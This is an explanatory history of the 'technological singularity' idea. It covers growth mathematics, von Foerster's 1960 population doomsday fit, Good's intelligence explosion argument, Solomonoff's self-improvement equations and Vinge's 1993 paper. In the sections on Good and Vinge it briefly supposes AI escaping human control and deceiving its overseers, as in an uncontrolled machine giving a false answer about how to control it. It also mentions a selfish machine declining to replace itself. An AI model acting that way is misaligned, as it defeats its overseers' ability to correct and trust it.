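# The Singularity: How the Idea of a Sudden Leap to Superintelligence Has Been Used and Criticised

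## What "singularity" means in mathematics and in talk about AI

A technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technological change becomes so fast, or so strange, that nobody can predict human affairs beyond it. Most writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word this way in conversation in the 1950s, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made it popular in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2026 several heads of AI companies announced that the singularity had begun, but they, Vinge and von Neumann probably did not all mean the same thing by the word.

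The usual trigger for a singularity is superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard. It requires a superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to finish perhaps ten times sooner. It uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) only for a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks.

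Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Its length depends partly on how a writer defines superintelligence, so the same events count as a shorter takeoff under Bostrom's definition than under DeepMind's.

Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that such a loop would end in an "intelligence explosion", runaway growth in machine intelligence as machines design better machines. The philosopher Toby Ord separates the loop from the explosion in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he counts as recursive self-improvement even cases in which humans still do almost all of the work or the gains soon fizzle out.

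### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity with a constant doubling time grows exponentially. If it starts at 1 and doubles every year, it reaches 1,024 after ten years and about a million after twenty, but it is still finite on any future date.

The curve 10/(10 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed, also starts at 1. It reaches 2 at year 5, 4 at year 7.5 and 8 at year 8.75, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The doubling times (5 years, 2.5, 1.25 and so on) add up to exactly ten years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 10. This is hyperbolic growth, and mathematicians call the point at year 10 a singularity.

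| Year | Doubling every year | 10/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 181 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 431 | 8 |
| 9.9 | 955 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 1,017 | 1,000 |
| 9.999 | 1,023 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | infinite |

The exponential is far ahead for almost the whole decade. The hyperbola overtakes it less than four days before the end.

In exponential growth, the rate of increase is proportional to the size, so dA/dt = kA, where A is the quantity and k is a constant. For the hyperbola in the table, the rate is proportional to the square of the size, with dA/dt = A²/10. It is growing at 10 per cent a year at size 1 and at 80 per cent a year at size 8. Any growth that eventually overtakes every exponential is super-exponential. Only some kinds of super-exponential growth reach infinity in finite time, and Ord works out which ones do.

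Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite, and Ord is not sure that any researcher in the field does. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical study of one growth model of automated AI research, notes that the model's builders treat the infinite point as where their equations stop working. Before that point, some limit that the equations leave out slows growth, and the curve becomes S-shaped. Ord points out that even Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose bestsellers made the singularity famous, thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

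The hyperbola can still be useful. If the curve in the table held until one month before year 10 and then failed completely, the quantity would still have grown 120-fold, with half of that rise coming in the month before the failure. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) complains that critics too often assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and then dismiss the subject as unphysical. Genewein and colleagues observe that people also commonly say "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid takeoff, including exponential ones, which contain no mathematical singularity.

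### Three claims under one word

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to sort out the confusion over the term in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each of the three schools a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one.

Kurzweil's school is known as accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the amount of change over a past lifetime is a poor guide to the amount over the next. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

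Yudkowsky called Vinge's school of thought the "event horizon" school. It holds that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that smarter minds would make a future different in kind. In the strong version, Vinge's followers go further and claim that a person would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do. For example, anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves could play chess at its level. They conclude that the future beyond superintelligence is absolutely unpredictable.

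Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. In this view, intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The school's strong claim, which borrows from nuclear physics, is that progress becomes a chain reaction if each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The reaction then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons until it reaches physical limits.

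Yudkowsky noticed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends today's computing trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the AI's behaviour is predictable, which the event-horizon school denies. They also assume that progress will continue at its old pace, which the explosion school denies.

Each claim can also be true alone. Acceleration, for example, could happen even if AI never became more capable than it is now, because hardware and software would still get cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends hold. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. That would change a great deal of office work without any superintelligence, and planners could track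 the falling cost year by year.

A singularity in the sense of a horizon does not require accelerating progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) allowed that biologists might be the first to reach superhuman intelligence, by improving the human brain. Even if this took a century of steady progress, and the resulting minds never improved themselves further, ordinary people would still be unable to guess what those minds would do.

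An intelligence explosion need not create a horizon beyond which prediction fails. A spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will win. Similarly, people who knew a self-improving system's goals or physical limits could predict something about where it would end up. An explosion also need not follow a long period of accelerating progress, since self-improvement could begin after decades of stagnation.

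Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature, including the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, but his three main groups were much the same as Yudkowsky's. Eden (2016), in *The Technological Singularity*, instead looked for what careful accounts share, and found a combination of superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. This definition is demanding enough to exclude a superintelligence that arrived gradually.

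Individual authors do not always fit into one school either. Yudkowsky places Vinge in the event horizon school, but the blogger Nikola Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, thinks he belongs equally to the intelligence explosion school. Vinge's own essay supports both readings. He calls superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity" and, a few pages later, uses the same phrase for the intellectual runaway. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, reports that researchers on AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) now seldom use the word "singularity".

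### The borrowing from mathematics and black holes

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or not smooth. The function 1/x has no value at zero. The absolute value of x, which turns negative numbers positive, has a singularity at zero because its graph has a sharp corner there, though nothing becomes infinite. Vinge (2005), in the slides for a conference talk, used this wider sense of a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know.

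Vinge used the physical image first. In a 1983 magazine column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that the coming change would be as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". This combines two parts of a black hole that physicists keep separate, the horizon and the singularity. According to Ruffini and Wheeler's *Introducing the black hole* (1971), a traveller who crosses the horizon can no longer escape the final collapse, but the collapse comes some finite time later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes the singularity as a breakdown in spacetime itself.

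The horizon blocks an outsider's view because no light escapes from behind it. Vinge's point about prediction therefore fits the horizon better than the centre, and Yudkowsky's label corrects the metaphor. The difference matters somewhat in practice. Saying that humanity has crossed the event horizon implies that there is no way back and that the worst of the strangeness is still ahead, while saying that the singularity is here implies that the old rules have already failed.

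### What "sudden" can mean

Most accounts of the singularity call it sudden, and the word can refer to a jump, to a short duration or to surprise.

A jump, or discontinuity, is a rise far above the earlier trend on a stated measure. Researchers often express its size as the number of years of past progress made at once. If chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and the next one gained 500, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. Because AI improves one system at a time, every progress curve rises in steps when seen close up. A step counts as a discontinuity only if it is much larger than the earlier ones, and deciding this takes some judgement.

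Writers disagree about how long fast and slow takeoffs last. Vinge suggested less than 100 hours for a "hard" takeoff and years for a "soft" one. *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of Bostrom's scheme, says that a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The LessWrong page *AI takeoff* counts even a takeoff lasting months as "hard". A takeoff of six months is therefore hard by LessWrong's definition, moderate by Bostrom's, and neither hard nor soft by Vinge's. The futurist David Wood, in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, defines the singularity as a "radical discontinuity" but allows it up to a decade, nearly 900 times as long as Vinge's 100 hours. "Fast takeoff" generally means one too short for society to respond, which most writers put at minutes to months. In a gradual takeoff, slightly weaker systems transform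 the world first, though the whole process may still be quick by historical standards.

Steady progress in machine intelligence can look like a sudden leap to some observers. Sandberg gives a model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line from far below it. People are bad at telling one degree of sub-human intelligence from another, so for years the machines seem stuck. Then they cross the narrow human range and the public sees a leap, though engineers with a good measuring instrument would have seen steady progress throughout.

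Something can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. The hyperbola in the table has no jump anywhere before year 10, its last stretch is extremely short, and anyone who knows the formula can predict it. This is why AISafety.info can describe the researcher Paul Christiano as a believer in a "slow takeoff" that still leads to hyperbolic growth. Conversely, a system could leap ten years ahead of the trend overnight and then take decades to become superintelligent.

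### Definition and forecast

Most of the later argument about the singularity comes back to whether a sudden transition is well defined and whether anybody could forecast one.

Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what the growing quantity on the vertical axis of these models should stand for, since there is no agreed conception of intelligence to measure. The choice of scale matters because the same history can be a straight line on one scale and an exponential on another, as in Sandberg's model. A claim of infinite growth depends a little less on the scale. Taking the logarithm of the hyperbola compresses large numbers, but the curve still reaches infinity at year 10. On a test marked out of 100, however, no system can score above 100, so every curve must flatten near the top whatever the system can do.

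When an event will happen and what it will lead to are separate unknowns in forecasting. Wood imagines a nuclear bomb with a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when it will go off, but the result will clearly be devastating. The event-horizon school has the opposite problem, since it might be able to predict the date of the singularity but not what will happen afterwards.

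The timing of a singularity is hard to predict because early growth can look nearly the same whether or not it leads to one. In the table, the hyperbola doubles once between year 0 and year 5. An exponential with a five-year doubling time does the same, and over those years the two curves never differ by more than about 6 per cent, so a modest measurement error would hide the difference. At year 10, the exponential reaches 4, while the hyperbola is infinite.

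## The first versions: von Neumann, von Foerster, Good and Solomonoff, 1958–1985

Von Neumann's remark about a singularity survives only because his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, wrote it down. In one sentence of an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". It seemed to the two men that these changes were approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

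The claim is modest. Ulam wrote only that a singularity appeared to be approaching, and he gave no date for it. He also wrote that human affairs could not continue as before, which is different from saying that nobody could predict them. He did not record when the conversation took place or how much of the wording was von Neumann's.

"Essential singularity" has a technical meaning, which both men knew. The hyperbola 10/(10 − t) has a simple kind of singularity at year 10, called a pole, where its value goes to infinity. Near an essential singularity, a function has no limit and comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. If von Neumann meant the phrase literally, he had wild behaviour in mind more than infinite growth, but one adjective from a remembered conversation is weak evidence of what he meant.

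Ulam's sentence doesn't mention machine intelligence, which is a little surprising because von Neumann spent much of his last decade on computers and a theory of automata. Ulam describes that work a few pages later without connecting it to the singularity. Vinge noticed the omission in 1993 and concluded that von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary technological progress. Von Neumann's 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can we survive technology*, suggests the same. He argued that industry had been able to spread into new territory since the eighteenth century but was now running out of room on Earth, so that its environment had become "undersized and underorganized". Someone with that worry could easily speak of a point past which things could not go on, even if he had no thinking machines in mind.

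### A singularity with a date

Two years after the obituary, the journal *Science* published a paper describing a mathematical singularity. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things.

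The three authors began with the ordinary equation for population growth, dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a stays constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. This produces an S-shaped curve, which fits the growth of fruit fly populations in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes quite well.

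Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might be different because they communicate. Creatures that can form coalitions stop playing against one another and start to play as a team against nature, and a bigger team may play better. So they let a rise with the population, as a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. The growth equation then becomes dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k), and its solution is

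N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where K is another constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. They called t₀ "doomsday".

To estimate the constants they collected 24 figures for world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958, and threw out any that seemed to be copies of one another. The best fit gave K = 179 billion, k = 0.990 and t₀ = 2026.87, with a typical gap of about 7 per cent between the data and the curve. Since k is so close to 1, the curve is nearly a plain hyperbola. The growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it is about 1 per cent a year with a century to go and about 10 per cent with a decade to go. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains. (The paper prints 0.445 instead of a half, but its own formula gives 0.50.)

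The figure 2026.87 falls in the middle of November 2026, but the authors gave it an error of plus or minus 5.50 years, so the fit put the date between the spring of 2021 and the spring of 2032. The exact day was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Newsweek that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). It is not clear how the fit landed on that date. With an error that wide, a small change in the choice of estimates would probably have moved it by weeks or months, so the authors had some room to arrange it.

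They tested the method, only partly in earnest. With the population evidence available in his own day, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 they expected to be right to within about ten years, since they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. That figure is somewhat misleading because it is a percentage of the years since the birth of Christ. In terms of people, the extrapolation ran from under 3 billion to infinity.

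They also ran the curve backwards and found that it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate for the start of the universe. They knew that the formula broke down at this end, and explained that its premise about communication fails for very small and scattered populations.

The paper closes with the debate over population control. Pessimists expected mass hunger, and optimists expected technology to keep up. Von Foerster and his colleagues sided with the optimists on food, since technology had kept up for a hundred generations, but they concluded that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death." They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. In 1960 this would have required roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. They mentioned laws, taxes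 and one-way emigration into space as possible means.

Newkey-Burden (2026) writes in *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* that the paper caused an "immediate stir". It came out as rapid population growth was becoming a public worry, eight years before Paul and Anne Ehrlich's bestseller *The Population Bomb*. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that most readers, then and now, were likely to get lost in the mathematics. He thinks the fixed date and the talk of squeezing made the article, and with it the analysis, memorable.

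### How the curve fared

The formula predicted world population well for about three decades. MacEachern says it began to fail around 1993, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also dates its failure to the 1990s. The table compares the curve with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Estimated population (billions) | Yearly growth on the curve |
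|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |

For the first thirty years the curve was too low, and in 1970 and 1980 the real population was more than a tenth above it. But the real growth rate had peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and was falling, while the growth rate on the curve kept rising. The two totals met in the early 1990s, and the real population has stayed below the curve since.

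The good fit around 1990 was therefore partly luck, because the curve had started too low and was overtaking a population whose growth had begun to slow. The population totals gave no reason to doubt the formula until about 1993, but the growth rate had fallen short by about 1980, when the curve implied 2.1 per cent and the world was growing at less than 2. Avi Blizovsky (2026), in *The Doomsday That Never Came*, a Hebrew article for the science site Hayadan, writes that for decades the equation beat most demographers. That may be true of the totals, but the mechanism behind the equation had stopped working much earlier.

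In October 2026, as the date approached, *Science* published a news story and a commentary by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Birchenall credited the paper with a new way of modelling and some early successes, then described its final failure. The general press mostly treated the date as a curiosity. In the Popular Science article *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, DeGeurin (2026) called the estimate "dead wrong" and noted that about 8.3 billion people are alive and that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates. BBC radio asked the mathematician Sarah Hart for her opinion, and in *News just in*, Hart (2026) remarked that for once the end of the world was not the fault of AI. Shendruk included the forecast in a collection of about 280 dated doomsday predictions that begins with one from a Jewish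 sect in the first century.

Several of the headlines said that scientists had predicted the end of the world, but in the paper's subtitle, population approaches infinity only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, objected to Birchenall's piece on similar grounds. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) argues that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster never expected a doomsday in 2026. On this reading, von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as the peoplo-stat. His larger point was that past data are a poor guide to any system that can adapt and regulate itself.

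The 1960 paper supports Rocha about the tone but is less clear about the limits. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that people did not need to wait for an outside mechanism because they could take control themselves, though setting up such control would be extraordinarily difficult. This reads more like a demand than a forecast. The global birth rate has since fallen to roughly half its 1960 level, as Shendruk notes, which is about the cut they asked for. No worldwide control mechanism brought this about. Cohen criticises von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children.

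### From population to the world economy

Later economists took the curve more seriously than its creators may have done. Michael Kremer offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Every person has some small chance of inventing something, and an invention is as useful to a billion people as to a million. So the percentage growth rate of technology, A, should be proportional to population, N: (dA/dt)/A = gN, where g is a constant. Kremer also assumed, with Malthus, that for most of history better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. If population rises in step with technology, its percentage growth rate is also proportional to N, so dN/dt is proportional to N² and population follows a hyperbola.

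Kremer found that this held roughly from a million years BC until recent times. The end of the last ice age also gave him a natural experiment, because rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa and from one another. By about 1500, the regions that had started with more people had the more advanced technology, as the theory predicts. To keep his model from reaching infinity, he added the assumption that people have fewer children once they become rich enough.

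In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman modelled economic output instead of population. He fitted a growth model with random shocks to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BC, and its median date for infinite output was 2047. He took this as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, not as a literal forecast, and he thought collapse was possible as well as explosive growth.

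The blogger Scott Alexander connected this history with AI in an essay read on the SSC Podcast (2019). He credits most of the good ideas to Paul Christiano and calls the whole argument very speculative. In his account, people once turned extra wealth into extra children, some of whom had new ideas, which created more wealth. This loop broke around 1960, when people stopped turning extra wealth into extra children. A machine that could do research would restore the loop, because money could then buy researchers directly.

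### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good described such a loop for machines a year before von Foerster's paper appeared. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once engineers had a good enough machine they could have it design a better one, and that at this point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Alan Turing had said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and probably take control. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of such ideas, credits Good with the more specific idea of a mechanism that would make the change rapid.

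The version that everybody quotes is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which grew out of talks he had given in October 1962 and January 1963. Most of it is about the brain. Good wanted to explain how groups of nerve cells might represent meaning, and Good gave about four pages to the value of ultraintelligent machines and twenty to cell assemblies. The argument itself takes only a few lines:

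1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

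The third step depends on who built the first machine. Good compares the machine with any single human. If one person had designed it, and it far surpassed that person at design, it could clearly design a better machine. In practice, a large community of engineers would design it, using tools and knowledge that took generations to build up. A machine could be a better designer than each of them and still be worse than all of them working together. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by defining superintelligence relative to tens of thousands of coordinated experts, but such a machine would be much harder to build.

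The fourth step does not follow from the premises alone. Suppose that the first machine scores 100 on a scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 120. If each later gain is half the previous one (10 points, then 5, and so on), every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 140. Good's argument shows that improvement could continue, but an explosion also requires that the gains do not shrink too quickly. Good also does not say how long each round would take. The philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt the argument with explicit premises to cover such gaps.

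A machine might also decline to design a better one even if it could. In an earlier version, Good (1962) wrote that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

People who quote Good often leave out the condition about docility in the fifth step. James Barrat complained about this in a book extract on Gizmodo, and added that readers also tend to miss the paper's opening sentence, which makes human survival depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* page, for example, keeps the opening but ends the famous sentence before the condition. Without the condition, Good sounds far more relaxed than he was.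 He thought that people needed the machine and that it might be dangerous. His condition is also rather circular, because it relies on the machine to explain how to keep it under control, and a machine that was not already under control might give a false answer.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Such a forecast can be reasonable and still fail, but Good gave no calculation that a reader could check, so it is hard to learn much from the failure. His guess that the first such machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up better, since today's leading AI systems do. He declined to guess about later generations, which machines would design.

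### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, expressed the loop in equations. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) lists milestones for the field, beginning with the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College where modern AI research started. The next was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take 1 to 50 years. It would be followed by machines that could improve themselves and read English, and then by a machine about as capable as a human in fields such as mathematics and science. The last two were machines that matched the whole community of computer scientists and machines that far exceeded it.

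Solomonoff expected the step from one human-level machine to a whole artificial community to take about ten years. There were at most several thousand creative computer scientists, and engineers could copy a trained machine cheaply, so ten thousand copies would be enough. The cost of computing was halving about every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial researchers as human ones, twice as many researchers would be working to lower that cost, and it would halve every two years.

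In a simplified version of Solomonoff's model, the first doubling of computing power takes two years, and the researchers are programs that then run twice as fast. They need one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so this version has a singularity after four years, just as the hyperbola 10/(10 − t) has one at t = 10. The four-year figure is not in Solomonoff's paper, where the model also includes money and gives several answers.

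He used two quantities. The size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, is c, and c = 1 at the start, before any money has gone into artificial researchers. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. The equations are

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community of researchers grows at a rate that depends on yearly spending, R, and on how much each dollar buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set the constant of proportionality, A, at 0.1733 so that a community of size 1 would halve the cost of computing every four years, the rate in 1985.

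It takes a few lines to combine them. The second equation means that dx/dt = Acx. Since the first gives x = (dc/dt)/R, this becomes dx/dt = (A/R)c(dc/dt), and integrating from the starting point gives x = 1 + (A/2R)(c² − 1). Putting that back into the first equation leaves

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the squared term outweighs the others, and the equation is almost the same as von Foerster's, in which population growth was proportional to N raised to the power 2.01. In both models, the number of minds grows faster as it increases, and it reaches infinity on a definite date.

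How soon Solomonoff's infinity arrives depends on spending. If R = 1, meaning that a year's budget at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community, it arrives after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51. An exact solution makes each of these about a tenth of a year shorter. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because the loop produces most of the growth once it has started.

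To assign dates to the model, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in 40 years, to $100 million in 2025. With a budget of $10 million a year, the model would reach infinity about 11 years later, in 2036. In an afterthought, he admitted that he might have underestimated the cost of brain-equivalent hardware by a factor of 3 to 10. But he thought he had overestimated the number of machines needed by at least as much, since the parts of one large machine would cooperate far better than separate scientists do.

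All this covers only hardware. The necessary ideas might come much later. The transcriber of the essay's online edition adds up Solomonoff's ranges for all the milestones and puts the last milestone between 2022 and 2076.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, and that "infinity is a bit high". He thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold within those 11 years, enough to produce a century of discoveries, from relativity to lasers and large computers, in a single year. Unlike Vinge, who concluded a few years later that the future would become unpredictable, Solomonoff expected forecasts to improve, because intelligent machines would build better models of society and have more computing power to run them. He was not sure that anyone would use the forecasts wisely.

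Solomonoff stated the most important assumption, that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Until then, a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, had kept costs falling. He foresaw enough new technologies to cut costs by several more factors of ten, but beyond those, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

The second equation also assumes, without any defence from Solomonoff, that progress is exactly proportional to the number of researchers. A hundred times as many would cut costs a hundred times as fast, without running short of good ideas or waiting for factories or experiments. He took the constant A from a single observation, the four-year halving time of his own day, which shows how fast the existing community was working but not what would happen if it grew. The infinity depends on this assumption.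 If the cost of computing kept halving every four years however many researchers there were, the same budget of $10 million a year would still pay for a growing artificial community, but after 11 years humans and machines together would amount to a little over four times the original human community.

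## Vinge's singularity and its first critics, 1983–1998

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In 1982 he sat on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field. In an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled saying there that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible", and comparing this to a black hole. He published the idea in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine Omni.

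Von Neumann had talked about accelerating change, and Solomonoff expected intelligent machines to improve people's forecasts. Vinge, by contrast, argued that there would be a barrier to prediction. Acceleration alone would only bring surprises closer together, but he expected something worse because people would no longer be the inventors. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he explained that "the creative impetus would not be from us", so the results would be in some sense unknowable.

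Vinge thought that people would be no more able to understand superhuman minds than a goldfish is to understand people. He liked to illustrate this by comparing the goldfish with Mark Twain. If a time machine brought Twain into the twenty-first century, he could understand the modern world after a day or two of explanation, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

### Writing about minds greater than one's own

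In the Omni column, Vinge complained that the singularity already troubled science-fiction writers. He said that to set a realistic story more than a century ahead, they had to imagine a nuclear war in between that held back progress enough to keep the world intelligible.

He had met a version of this problem early in his career. After his story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), he proposed a sequel about a character with superhuman intelligence, and the editor John W. Campbell turned it down because he thought nobody could write it. Classics of Science Fiction's *If we cant imagine human superintelligence can we describe it in fiction* (2025) calls this silly, since Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. The comparison is only partly fair. A writer in 1940 could describe a rocket from the outside, but a story told from inside a superhuman mind needs ideas that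 the writer must think of first. Writers can partly get around this by spending a month on a solution that the character finds in a second, but that only portrays a very fast human mind, and Vinge meant something beyond that.

Vinge mostly kept superhuman minds offstage in his own novels. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people who have skipped ahead in time find an Earth that the rest of humanity has left behind, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), physics rules out superhuman intelligence in some regions of the galaxy. He told Lightspeed that he made this "magical assumption" to get round the limits that the singularity imposed on him. The prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), takes place entirely inside such a region. He described it to the magazine Prometheus (1999) as about as good as things could get "if hardware progress levels off".

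### The 1993 paper

Vinge made the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity.
3. The links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman.
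4. Biologists improve the human brain.

Vinge devoted much of the paper to close links between people and computers, which he called intelligence amplification, though most readers think only of pure AI. He thought amplification would be easier than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. He had also hoped it would be safer, but by the end of the paper he was no longer sure. An informal reviewer had warned him that it would create "a rather sinister elite", and he thought people have an evolved tendency towards deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack.

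The first three routes depend on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge estimated from this trend that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years.

Vinge expected progress to speed up afterwards because of what he called simulation. Natural selection tests each design in the real world, through the survival of animals. People can run through "what if" questions in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would leave people as far behind as people had left other animals. They could also create more intelligent successors, as Good had argued, each on a shorter time scale. The argument's weak point is that researchers cannot simulate what they do not yet understand. A drug or a new material usually needs a physical test, and faster thinking does not shorten the test.

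"Shortly after, the human era will be ended," Vinge wrote in the abstract. He considered extinction possible, but his main point was that people would lose control of events. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He admitted that he could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two later, such as the rise of humankind among the animals.

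#### Signs that it will not happen

Vinge also tried to imagine what people would see if no singularity were coming. One possibility was that the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose were right to argue that machines could not have minds. Another was that the brain was far more powerful than most researchers believed. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority of participants thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. The majority expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do a great deal of computing, in which case the brain could be as much as ten billion times more powerful than those computers.

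In that case, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complicated chips. There would be very powerful computers, but nothing would wake up. People would probably remember the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. In fact, total computing power kept growing. Chip makers largely stopped raising clock speeds in the mid-2000s, mainly because of heat, but they added more processors.

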